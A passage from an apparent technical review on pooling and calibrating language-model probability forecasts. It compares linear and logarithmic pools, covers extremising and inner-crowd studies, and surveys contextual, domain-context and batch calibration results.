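| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 90% |

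By the same formula, averaging $m$ prompts reduces the variance by $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(1-1/m)$, so each added prompt helps less than the last. Whatever the correlation, two prompts achieve half of the reduction available from an unlimited number, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. If the single run of GPT-5.1 was typical, averaging its ten runs captured about 90% of the possible gain, and averaging an unlimited number would have lowered the Brier score only from 0.142 to about 0.141.

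The best data on this levelling off come from people. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a large transparent container. Dutch casinos ran the competition in three successive years, each with a €100,000 prize, and many visitors guessed more than once. The researchers split the error of each guess, on a logarithmic scale, into a bias common to everyone, a persistent individual bias, and random noise that varied between guesses. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging different people's guesses also reduces the individual biases.

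The variance of the individual biases was about twice that of the noise, so two guesses by the same person had a correlation of about two-thirds after removing the common bias. The average of unlimited guesses from one person would therefore be only as accurate as the average of one guess each from about 1.5 people.

Averaging over prompts likewise does not remove a language model's persistent error, and even averaging over models would not remove errors common to all of them.

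### Forecasters that share no credence

Averaging can improve forecasts even when the forecasters have no single underlying credence. Ariely and colleagues found that averaging the probability estimates of as few as two to six people can bring a substantial improvement, though the average need not be a belief that any of them holds.

The same is true of different language models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined the forecasts of five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. They scored them on a rescaled log scale, where always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their forecasts were very similar. Adding a model that Aitchison and colleagues had fine-tuned for forecasting gained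 about 2.7.

Aitchison and colleagues also tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models. The best team took two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 worsened the score by 1.7 points, even though it ranked only third on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1 points. The margins are uncertain because they chose the team on the same 113 questions used to score it and give no confidence intervals. But the pattern fits the correlated-error formula, since Grok 4's forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

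### One mind averaged with itself

Psychologists have also averaged the same person's repeated answers, which is closer to prompt ensembling. In one study by Ariely and colleagues, 64 students gave a probability from 0% to 100% for each of a set of statements comparing the populations of two large American cities, then judged the same statements again later in the session. Averaging a person's two answers helped only a little compared with averaging different people's answers. Ariely and colleagues attributed this to one person's judgments overlapping more than different people's do.

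Litvinova and colleagues reanalysed these data along with two other datasets. In all three, the average of a person's two judgments had a better Brier score than the first judgment, although the median correlation between the two judgments was between 0.5 and 0.85. They also simulated pairs of independent judgments on questions that people got right only 20% of the time, and averaging still improved the Brier score by 0.028. The identity explains why, since averaging helps whenever the judgments differ, whether or not they tend towards the truth.

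Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether people could estimate more accurately by deliberately disagreeing with themselves. They asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events, and the first estimates were off by about 131 years. About half the students then just estimated again. Herzog and Hertwig told the others to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again on that basis. The table compares the gains in accuracy over the first estimate.

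| First estimate averaged with | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| The same student's repeated estimate | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same student's deliberately different estimate | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another student's estimate | 7.1 | 17.6% |

The deliberately different estimates made 72% of the students who gave them more accurate and 24% less accurate. Critics have argued that such estimates have no advantage over simple repetition when the measure of accuracy doesn't depend on how often people repeat their first answer exactly. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight studies, including their critics' own, as evidence that averaging one person's estimates improves accuracy. So the dispute is over whether asking for a deliberately different estimate helps more than simply asking again.

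Vul and Pashler (2008) found that averaging a person's two estimates helped more when some time passed between them, and reasoned that delay makes the estimates more independent. Van Dolder and van den Assem saw the same pattern in the casino data. The correlation between a player's first two estimates fell from above 0.8 when the player entered them together to about 0.5 when several weeks separated them, and the gain from averaging rose from 16–18% to about 30%. However, the players chose their own timing, and a preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment found no benefit from delay.

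Averaging several answers from one person may improve accuracy for at least two reasons. The person may have a fixed estimate and report it with random error. Or, as Vul and Pashler suggest, each answer may be a new sample from an internal probability distribution, so the person has no single estimate to report. Both explanations predict that averaging helps, and that it helps more when the answers are less correlated.

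### What averaging may not improve

The identity guarantees only that the pool scores at least as well as its members do on average, so the pool can still do worse than most of them. In the casino's 2013 competition, the container held 12,564 objects and the arithmetic mean of all the guesses was 74,936. Across the three years, the mean was more accurate than only 10–14% of the individual guesses. This is consistent with the identity because a few enormous guesses raised the average squared error even more than they raised the mean.

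A pool may also do worse than the best single prompt. On any one yes-or-no question it can't do better, because the mean lies between the highest and the lowest forecast and one of these is nearest to the outcome. It can beat every prompt over many questions if different prompts do best on different questions. For two prompts whose errors average zero, the mean of both has a smaller expected squared error than the better prompt alone when

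$$r^2 + 2\rho r < 3$$

where $r$ is the standard deviation of the worse prompt's errors divided by that of the better prompt's. With uncorrelated errors, the worse prompt's typical error can be up to 73% larger and averaging still helps. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 30%, and at 0.9 it is only 5%. Adding a poor prompt to a set of similar ones is therefore more likely to hurt than to help.

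A poor prompt can make the gain from averaging look larger. Suppose three prompts give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a researcher adds a fourth that gives 0.1, and the event happens. The pool's gain over its average member grows from 0.02 to 0.08, but its Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.20.

Accuracy has no such guarantee. Suppose three prompts give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and it does not happen. Two of the prompts favoured the right answer, but the mean of all three, 0.57, favours the wrong one, even though its Brier score of 0.32 is better than the members' average of 0.38. Majority voting can also lower accuracy. If three prompts each have an independent 40% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Wood and colleagues prove that, for accuracy, no way of combining answers has a gain that depends only on how much the answers differ.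 In practice, Yang and colleagues' rewordings improved calibration but lowered accuracy.

Averaging does not always improve calibration, because it tends to pull probabilities towards the middle. This helps an overconfident model but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

### What a better score supports

A linear pool always has a better Brier score than its prompts have on average, unless all the prompts give identical answers. The size of the gain measures only how much the answers vary. A model that had a stable credence and reported it without error would gain nothing from averaging, so a large gain is a sign of inconsistency.

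Comparisons that the pool could have lost are more informative. A researcher can compare the pool with the best single prompt, chosen on separate questions, or with the same number of repeated runs of one prompt. Beating these would show that the pool is a useful forecaster, but not whether its answers reflect a latent credence.

Two models could give the same answers to every prompt in a test even if Model A has a latent credence for every question, which each wording distorts a little, and Model B has none and simply associates different wordings with different fragments of its training text. Their Brier scores, their gains from pooling and the rate at which those gains level off would then be the same, so we couldn't tell from these results which model has a credence. Adding prompts until the average settles on a stable number doesn't help either, because the average of forecasts drawn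 uniformly at random between 0 and 1 also settles, at 0.5.

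## Should probabilities be averaged directly or on the log-odds scale?

If three prompts give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the linear pool, which is their arithmetic mean, is 0.797. The logarithmic pool averages their log-odds, which are 0, 2.20 and 4.60. The mean is 2.26, which converts back to a probability of 0.906.

The same 0.906 comes from taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for "yes" and of those for "no", then rescaling the two results to add up to 1. For $m$ prompts,

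$$p_{\log} = \frac{\left(\prod_k p_k\right)^{1/m}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \Big(\prod_k p_k\Big)^{1/m} + \Big(\prod_k (1-p_k)\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here the geometric means are 0.764 and 0.079, so the normalising constant $Z$ is their sum, 0.843. If a question has more than two answers, $Z$ is the sum of all their geometric means.

The logarithmic pool is much more sensitive to changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. Raising the third probability from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the linear pool from 0.797 to 0.800 and the logarithmic pool from 0.906 to 0.954.

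### What each pool preserves

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys ways of combining experts' opinions. Statisticians often choose between these rules by their properties, such as how they behave when answers are merged.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Linear pool | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
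| Logarithmic pool | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both prompts give Canberra 0.60, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0.83, because the prompts disagree about the wrong answers and the geometric mean lowers the probability of answers they disagree on. If a researcher merges Sydney and Melbourne into "another city" before pooling, the logarithmic pool gives Canberra 0.60. The linear pool gives 0.60 either way because it respects marginalisation, which means that merging answers before or after pooling makes no difference. McConway proved in 1981 that this property is equivalent to making the pooled probability of an event depend only on the individual probabilities for that event (Dietrich and List, 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*). With three or more possible outcomes, linear pools are the only ones that have this property and also preserve any distribution on which all the prompts agree.

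For language models, the result of a logarithmic pool therefore depends on how the researcher groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" in Dixon's example.

The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if the event happens as if it does not, so that Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by 4. For forecasts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the logarithmic pool gives 0.975 in either order. The linear pool gives 0.923 if the updating comes first and 0.940 if the pooling does. A pool that is unaffected by the order is called externally Bayesian. Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool has this property.

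When a question has three or more possible answers, a pool that respects marginalisation and is externally Bayesian must give all the weight to one member. Genest called a consensus that ignores all but one opinion "generally unacceptable". This conflict doesn't arise for yes-or-no questions, because they have no answers to merge.

Zeros also affect the two pools differently. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a "veto effect" in which the logarithmic pool gives an outcome zero probability if any member does, whatever the other members give. The linear pool has no such effect. Very small probabilities have a similar but weaker effect on the logarithmic pool, so two prompts at 0.9 and one at 0.0001 give a linear pool of 0.60 and a logarithmic pool of 0.17. If every answer has a zero from some prompt, the logarithmic pool is undefined.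 This is a practical problem for researchers who estimate probabilities by counting sampled answers, since 16 samples often all give the same answer and every other answer is then estimated at zero.

### The log score of the logarithmic pool

The earlier claim that the logarithmic pool improves the log score by the same amount whatever happens follows from its formula. Let $q_k$ be the probability that prompt $k$ gave to what happened. The pool's probability for it is the geometric mean of the $q_k$ divided by $Z$, so

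$$-\ln p_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}(-\ln q_k) + \ln Z$$

The pool's log score is therefore better than its members' average by $-\ln Z$. This gain is never negative, because a geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean and the arithmetic means add up to 1, so $Z$ is at most 1. In the example the gain is $-\ln 0.843 = 0.17$.

| Log score (lower is better) | Event happens | Event does not happen |
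|---|---|---|
| Average of the three prompts | 0.27 | 2.53 |
| Linear pool, 0.797 | 0.23 | 1.59 |
| Logarithmic pool, 0.906 | 0.10 | 2.36 |

The logarithmic pool scores better than the average member in both columns, but it beats the linear pool only if the event happens. Its expected score is better than the linear pool's only if the event's probability is above about 86%, so its guaranteed gain over the average member is no reason to prefer it to the linear pool.

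*Information from coincidences* (2026) gives another interpretation of $-\ln Z$, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of the pool from its members. No other distribution has a smaller average divergence from them. Like the spread in the Brier identity, the gain measures how much the prompts disagree, and its definition does not involve a latent credence.

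### The choice of scale is an assumption about noise

Suppose a model has a latent credence of 0.953, or 3 in log-odds. Two wordings shift the log-odds by −2 and +2, so the model reports probabilities of 0.731 and 0.993, which are 1 and 5 in log-odds. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.862, while averaging the log-odds gives 3, which recovers the latent credence exactly.

This works because the errors were symmetric in log-odds. If a latent credence of 0.85 instead produces reports of 0.75 and 0.95, the errors are symmetric in probability, so the linear pool recovers 0.85 while the logarithmic pool gives 0.88. Choosing a scale for averaging therefore means assuming that the errors cancel on that scale. Log-odds are the more natural choice near 0 and 1 because they are unbounded.

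A researcher may want to estimate how often users who phrase a question in different ways will get a particular answer, rather than the model's latent credence. The linear pool is then correct without any assumption about noise, because it is the probability of getting that answer from a wording picked at random.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives an example of what averaging can miss. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip and estimate the probability that the coin is two-headed. If both see heads, each should say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5, because two heads are stronger evidence than one.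 The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which combination is right.

Working through every result for two different flips shows what happens to the linear pool.

| Flips | Forecasts | Linear pool | Chance that the coin is two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One head, one tail | 0.67 and 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two tails | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

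Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the pooled forecast is not. The coin is two-headed 80% of the time when the pooled forecast is 0.67, and never when it is 0.33.

The reason is general. If a forecast $p$ is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, $v$. Take two calibrated forecasts with the same variance and a correlation of $c$ between them. Their mean also has a covariance of $v$ with the outcome, but its variance is only $v(1+c)/2$. A straight line fitted to predict the outcome from the mean therefore has a slope of

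$$\frac{v}{v(1+c)/2} = \frac{2}{1+c}$$

The slope exceeds 1 unless the forecasts always agree, so outcomes vary more than the pool predicts. At a correlation of 0.9 the slope is only 1.05, and at a correlation of zero it is 2.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in a 2010 paper that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated probability forecasts is underconfident. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, credit them with this general theorem and extend it to forecasts of other quantities, such as economic growth.

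The usual remedy is to extremise the pool, for example by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 1.5 turns a pool of 0.906 into 0.968. Satopää and Ungar point out that the pool should move away from the base rate, the share of such events that happen, rather than always away from 0.5. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 0.30, the forecasters have some evidence for rain, so extremising should raise the forecast even though it is below 0.5.

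### Two reasons to extremise

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) separates two causes of an average that is too cautious. One is the compression of the probability scale at its ends. Random error can move a credence of 0.95 much further down than up, so it pulls the mean towards 0.5, as when 0.953 became 0.862. Baron and colleagues say this compression does not affect the median and arguably does not affect the mean of the log-odds.

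The other cause is missing information. A sensible forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence gives a cautious probability. When several forecasters have seen different parts, the group has more evidence than any member, so its forecast should be more confident than theirs. This problem affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log-odds.

Satopää and colleagues describe two views of why forecasts differ. In the measurement-error view, forecasters all estimate one true probability with random error, so it is natural to average their estimates. They find this implausible for human forecasters because it implies that everyone is trying to apply the same procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes. In their alternative view, forecasts differ because forecasters have different information or use different parts of it.

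They turn this into a model in which each forecaster sees a fixed share of the total evidence and any two forecasters have some of that evidence in common. The right amount of extremising then depends on the overlap. The table below shows the results of their formula for five forecasters who each see a tenth of the evidence. The factor multiplies the average on the probit scale, which is similar to the log-odds scale, and the last column applies it to an average forecast of 0.60.

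| Share of each forecaster's evidence that another also sees | Extremising factor | 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| 0% | 6.71 | 0.96 |

The measurement-error view is much more plausible for prompts than for people, because rewordings of a question all go through the same procedure, with the same weights learned from the same training text. But Satopää and colleagues' view does not require separate sources, because two forecasters with the same information may use different parts of it. Similarly, one wording may lead the model to use a fact about Canberra's latitude, and another a fact about its climate.

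### Would a need to extremise show that prompts draw on different information?

If a pool of many wordings predicts outcomes better after extremising, that doesn't by itself show that the answers lack a single latent credence. Differences in information can cause the improvement, but so can scale compression. In the example with reports at log-odds of 1 and 5, there was one credence and no difference in information, yet the linear pool of 0.862 needs its log-odds multiplied by 1.64 to reach 0.953.

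Baron and colleagues suggest that the median can, in principle, help separate the two causes, because compressing a scale does not change which value is in the middle. If the median also needs extremising, compression is not the whole explanation. The mean of the log-odds offers a similar check, provided the errors are symmetric on that scale.

Even then, the model's own miscalibration can distort the result. If its latent credences are too cautious, they need extremising even when every prompt uses the same information. Overconfidence can instead hide differences in the information the prompts use. For example, if two prompts use independent evidence and the event starts at even odds, the correct log-odds are the sum of the log-odds that each piece of evidence justifies. If each prompt yields twice the log-odds it should, the mean of the two equals that sum, and no extremising is needed.

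Recalibrating each prompt first does not solve the problem either. Suppose latent log-odds vary normally around zero from question to question, the latent credences are calibrated, and each prompt adds independent normal error with the same variance as the latent log-odds. The best estimate of the latent log-odds from one report is then half of that report. From ten reports, it is 0.91 times their mean, because averaging cancels most of the error. A researcher who halves each of the ten reports before averaging must therefore multiply the result by 1.82 to get the best estimate, even though all ten prompts measure the same latent credence. Calibrated reports that differ need extremising after averaging, whether they differ because of noise or because they reflect different evidence.

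### Comparisons on language-model forecasts

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared pooling rules on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about real events. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In each group they set aside the model with the best Brier score and combined the others in pairs, 1,121 in all. They fit the learned rules' model weights on half of the questions and scored every rule on the other half.

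| Rule | Pairs that match or beat both members | Pairs that match or beat the group's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 61.5% | 4.6% |
| Linear pool, learned weights | 95.7% | 28.1% |
| Logarithmic pool, learned weights | 91.2% | 7.5% |

With equal weights, the choice of scale made little difference. The linear pool was slightly ahead on both measures in the table, but the logarithmic pool came within 5% of the best model's Brier score for more pairs (33.5% against 30.8%).

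The large advantage of the learned linear pool is harder to interpret, because its weights did not have to add up to 1. In a further test on nine groups with more than 4,000 shared questions each, the weights of the best linear pair added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. These weights turn two forecasts of 0.5 into a pooled forecast of between 0.33 and 0.40. The learned logarithmic pool cannot do this, because it has no constant term and so always turns two forecasts of 0.5 into 0.5. In one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large were the best pair under both rules, with a Brier score of 0.148 for the linear rule and 0.170 for the logarithmic one. The linear weights for that pair added up to 0.66, so some of the linear rule's advantage may come from lowering all the forecasts rather than from averaging on the probability scale.

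Recalibration alone did not explain the gains from combining models. When Peng and colleagues fitted a slope and a constant to each model's own log-odds, the best recalibrated model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups. That test does not show which scale is better, because they did not add a constant to the learned logarithmic pool.

The learned logarithmic weights also show that the extremising factor is a poor guide to differences in information. The sum of the weights acts as this factor, moving the pooled probability away from 0.5 when it is above 1 and towards 0.5 when it is below 1. For the best pairs, the sum was between 0.65 and 0.85 in all nine of the larger comparisons. In the main test, it was above 1 in nine groups and below 1 in seven. Pairs of different models, often from different companies, are more likely to have different information than two wordings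 put to the same model. If even these pairs often need a factor below 1, then such a factor for a prompt ensemble would not show that its prompts all use the same information.

These comparisons pool forecasts from different models, not different prompts. According to Peng and colleagues, ForecastBench compared the median with two geometric means on pools of nine forecasts, from three models with three prompts each. Because every pool mixed models with prompts, the comparison does not show which rule works best across prompts for a single model.

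*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) considers repeated answers from one model on a different task, estimating the coefficients of a statistical regression before seeing the data. Each answer gives a mean and a measure of uncertainty. The paper analyses a logarithmic pool that adds up the evidence in the answers instead of averaging it, so ten equally uncertain answers give a pooled estimate with a tenth of the variance of a single answer. This is correct if the answers have independent errors. If they share a bias, the pooled estimate settles on the wrong value while its stated uncertainty keeps shrinking as answers are added. The paper reports that repeated answers from one model violate the independence assumption. Its alternative is a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the linear mixture of the answers. That variance is never below the average variance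 of the separate answers.

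## What does calibration with a content-free input correct?

If the model is biased towards the same answer under every prompt, pooling cannot remove that bias. Contextual calibration is meant to measure the bias from the model's answer to a content-free input, such as "N/A", and subtract it.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced the method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) after finding large swings in GPT-3's accuracy. One of their tasks was to label film review sentences from SST-2, a balanced dataset, as positive or negative. Reordering the same four labelled demonstrations could move the accuracy of the smallest of three GPT-3 models from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. With one negative and one positive demonstration, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when it came second.

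Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases:

- **Majority-label bias** favours answers that are frequent among the demonstrations. In a test of factual knowledge with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the demonstrations, although only 24.7% should have.
- **Recency bias** favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive demonstrations and one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of sentences negative.
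- **Common-token bias** favours words that are common in the training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Together, these biases typically shifted all the model's probabilities in the same direction. With one sentiment prompt, accuracy was poor because the model gave many negative sentences a probability of "Positive" above 0.5. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold for a positive label to 0.68, accuracy reached 94%. The model's probabilities already separated most positive sentences from negative ones, but the 0.5 threshold was too low.

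### Dividing by the answer to "N/A"

Contextual calibration estimates where the line should be without any labelled data beyond the demonstrations. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the prompt has one negative and one positive demonstration, followed by "N/A" as the text to label. GPT-3 gives "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, where they argue that it should ideally be 50%. They correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input. If $p(y)$ is the answer probability of $y$ for a real input and $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ is its probability for the content-free one, the rescaled result is

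$$p_{\text{cal}}(y) = \frac{p(y)/p_{\text{cf}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')/p_{\text{cf}}(y')}$$

Suppose the model assigns a review a probability of 0.65 for "Positive". Dividing by the content-free probabilities gives 0.65/0.618 = 1.05 for "Positive" and 0.35/0.382 = 0.92 for "Negative", which rescale to 0.53 and 0.47. A second review starts at 0.55 for "Positive". Dividing gives 0.89 and 1.18, so the probability of "Positive" falls to 0.43 and the answer changes to "Negative".

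With two answers, the division is a subtraction on the log-odds scale:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{cal}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p) - \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{cf}})$$

| Input | Probability of "Positive" | Log-odds | Log-odds after subtracting 0.48 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Second review | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0.43 |
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |

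The correction shifts the log-odds of every input by the same 0.48. It therefore never changes which of two reviews has the higher probability of being positive, and it can't improve a model's ability to tell good reviews from bad ones. It changes the model's answers only by moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. By construction, "N/A" ends up with equal probabilities for all the answers, which is 0.5 each when there are two.

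Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word. They report gains in accuracy of up to 30 points. Without demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 went from 43.9% to 73.9% at sorting news articles into four topics. The gains were much smaller where the model already did well. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 went from 93.6% to 94.3%.

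The correction also made accuracy vary less between prompts. With four demonstrations on the news task, the standard deviation of the largest model's accuracy across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. This suggests that much of the difference between the prompts came from each one having a different offset.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of content-free input. With one demonstration on SST-2, it was 66.5% without correction, 74.2% with "N/A", 69.1% with "the" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

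Zhao and colleagues compare contextual calibration to zeroing a weighing scale before use. They note that this goal differs from statistical calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.

### When the content-free input carries content

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a bias that an input of "N/A" does not reveal. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to label tweets as "neutral" or "hate". When the input was a string of random English words, the model favored neither label. When the random words came from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the dataset was nearly balanced between the two classes. They call this domain-label bias, and suggest that it arises because a subject's vocabulary is associated with one of the labels. For instance, words common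 in medical notes probably occur more often with "sick" than with "healthy".

Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with words drawn at random from the unlabelled test inputs, making each random text as long as an average input. The researcher averages the answer probabilities over 20 of these texts, then divides the real input's answer probabilities by the averages. On three sets of tweets, without demonstrations, GPT-J's average macro-F1 (a score that gives each class equal weight) was 56.0 uncorrected, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration.

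Fei and colleagues also found that "N/A" is not neutral. On three sentiment datasets, correcting with "N/A" biased GPT-J towards "positive", and a longer string of "N/A" biased it further. Since the method divides each label's probability by its probability given "N/A", GPT-J's predictions for "N/A" were presumably slightly negative.

The problem is worse when an input has two parts. In QNLI, a model must label a question and a sentence as "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that using "N/A" for both the question and the sentence pushes the model towards "entailment", because the two texts match. They suspect that strings of random words also create accidental links between the two parts.

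Their alternative, batch calibration, uses a batch of real test inputs instead of an artificial one. The researcher averages each answer's log-probability over the batch and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability for every input. With two answers, this means subtracting the average log-odds from each input's log-odds. The method needs no labels, and about ten inputs were enough for good results. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model, with one demonstration per class.

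| Accuracy (%) | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
| PaLM 2-S, mean of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L, mean of 13 tasks | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's QNLI score by 24 points and also lowered its average over all 13 tasks, many of which involve comparing two texts.

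Batch calibration has its own weakness, because the correction for one question depends on the other questions in the batch. Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" to eight questions and "no" to two. Its log-odds for "yes" are 1 for four of the eight, 3 for the other four, and −2 for the two "no" questions. The average is 1.2. Subtracting it turns the log-odds of 1 into −0.2, so four correct answers flip to "no" and accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. In a balanced batch, those four answers might not have flipped.

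### Estimating the offset from labelled or nearby examples

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. Their method subtracts the same kind of average as batch calibration, but takes it from a separate set with equal numbers of each answer. In the example above, the log-odds in such a set would average 2 for the "yes" questions and −2 for the "no" questions, so the overall average would be 0 and nothing would change. They found that 100 labelled questions usually gave a stable correction.

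They tested 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. All leaned moderately towards "no" on yes-or-no questions. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually had weaker biases. The table shows, in percentage points, how three corrections changed the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1.

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
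|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading comprehension, yes or no) | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Arithmetic (yes or no) | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| SNLI (entailment, three answers) | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Social science (four options) | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Contextual calibration was the best method on SNLI, but it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points on all four groups of multiple-choice questions. Batch calibration and RBCorr changed accuracy little on those questions, probably because the model's answers were already nearly balanced. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, contextual calibration lowered accuracy on these questions by at most 1.7 points, but its gains on other tasks were also mostly smaller.

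An offset measured in one setting seldom works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. By that standard, 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did 10% of transfers between models or between prompts. The offset therefore depends on the particular combination of model, prompt and task, rather than being a fixed property of the model such as a general bias against answering "yes".

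The offset can even change from one question to the next, because some systems choose different demonstrations for each question, usually ones that resemble it. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the offset from how improbable each demonstration's label was to the model. This raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 74.1% to 78.7% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Repeating contextual calibration for every question instead lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 72.8%. They also found that Qwen2.5 tended to avoid recently shown labels, the reverse of GPT-3's recency bias, so researchers can't infer the direction of a bias from results on an older model.

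The estimate can also come from the prompt's own demonstrations. *Beyond Performance* (2024) removes each demonstration in turn, gives the model its text as the question, and averages the resulting probabilities. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this method beat contextual and domain-context calibration by a wide margin, although considerable bias remained.

### Does a constant offset separate bias from evidence?

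All these two-answer corrections rest on the same picture. For question $i$, the log-odds of the model's answer are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_i) = \theta_i + b$$

where $\theta_i$ reflects what the model makes of the question and $b$ is a push that the prompt gives to every question. This is the credence-plus-error equation with an error that stays the same from question to question. If one value of $b$ repairs the answers to hundreds of questions, the two parts are at least separable in practice.

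Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested this in an extreme case, where a model gives almost every input the same label. They used five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, including three diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations, four for each of two labels. They also varied the label words, so that the label for a film review might be "ancient" or "modern" instead of "positive" or "negative". In 45 of 86 combinations of model and label words, the model gave at least 80% of the inputs the same label.

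Contextual calibration restored a reasonable balance between the labels in 16 of the 45 cases. Subtracting the batch average did so in all 45, which Guo and Yuan call the formal signature of a bias that does not depend on the input. But subtracting an average always leaves some inputs above zero and some below it, so a model that produced random numbers would usually look balanced afterwards too. Accuracy recovered in 36 cases, which is better evidence of such a bias. In those cases the model's log-odds still ranked the inputs sensibly, though nearly all of them fell on the same side of zero. In the other nine, the log-odds held no information about the input, so no offset could help.

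The content-free inputs often failed because they captured only part of the offset. In the 38 most severe cases, Guo and Yuan compared the log-odds for content-free inputs with the average log-odds for real inputs. In 18 of these cases, the content-free value was less than 55% of the real average, and contextual calibration repaired none of the 18. The rest of the offset appeared only when the model labeled real sentences.

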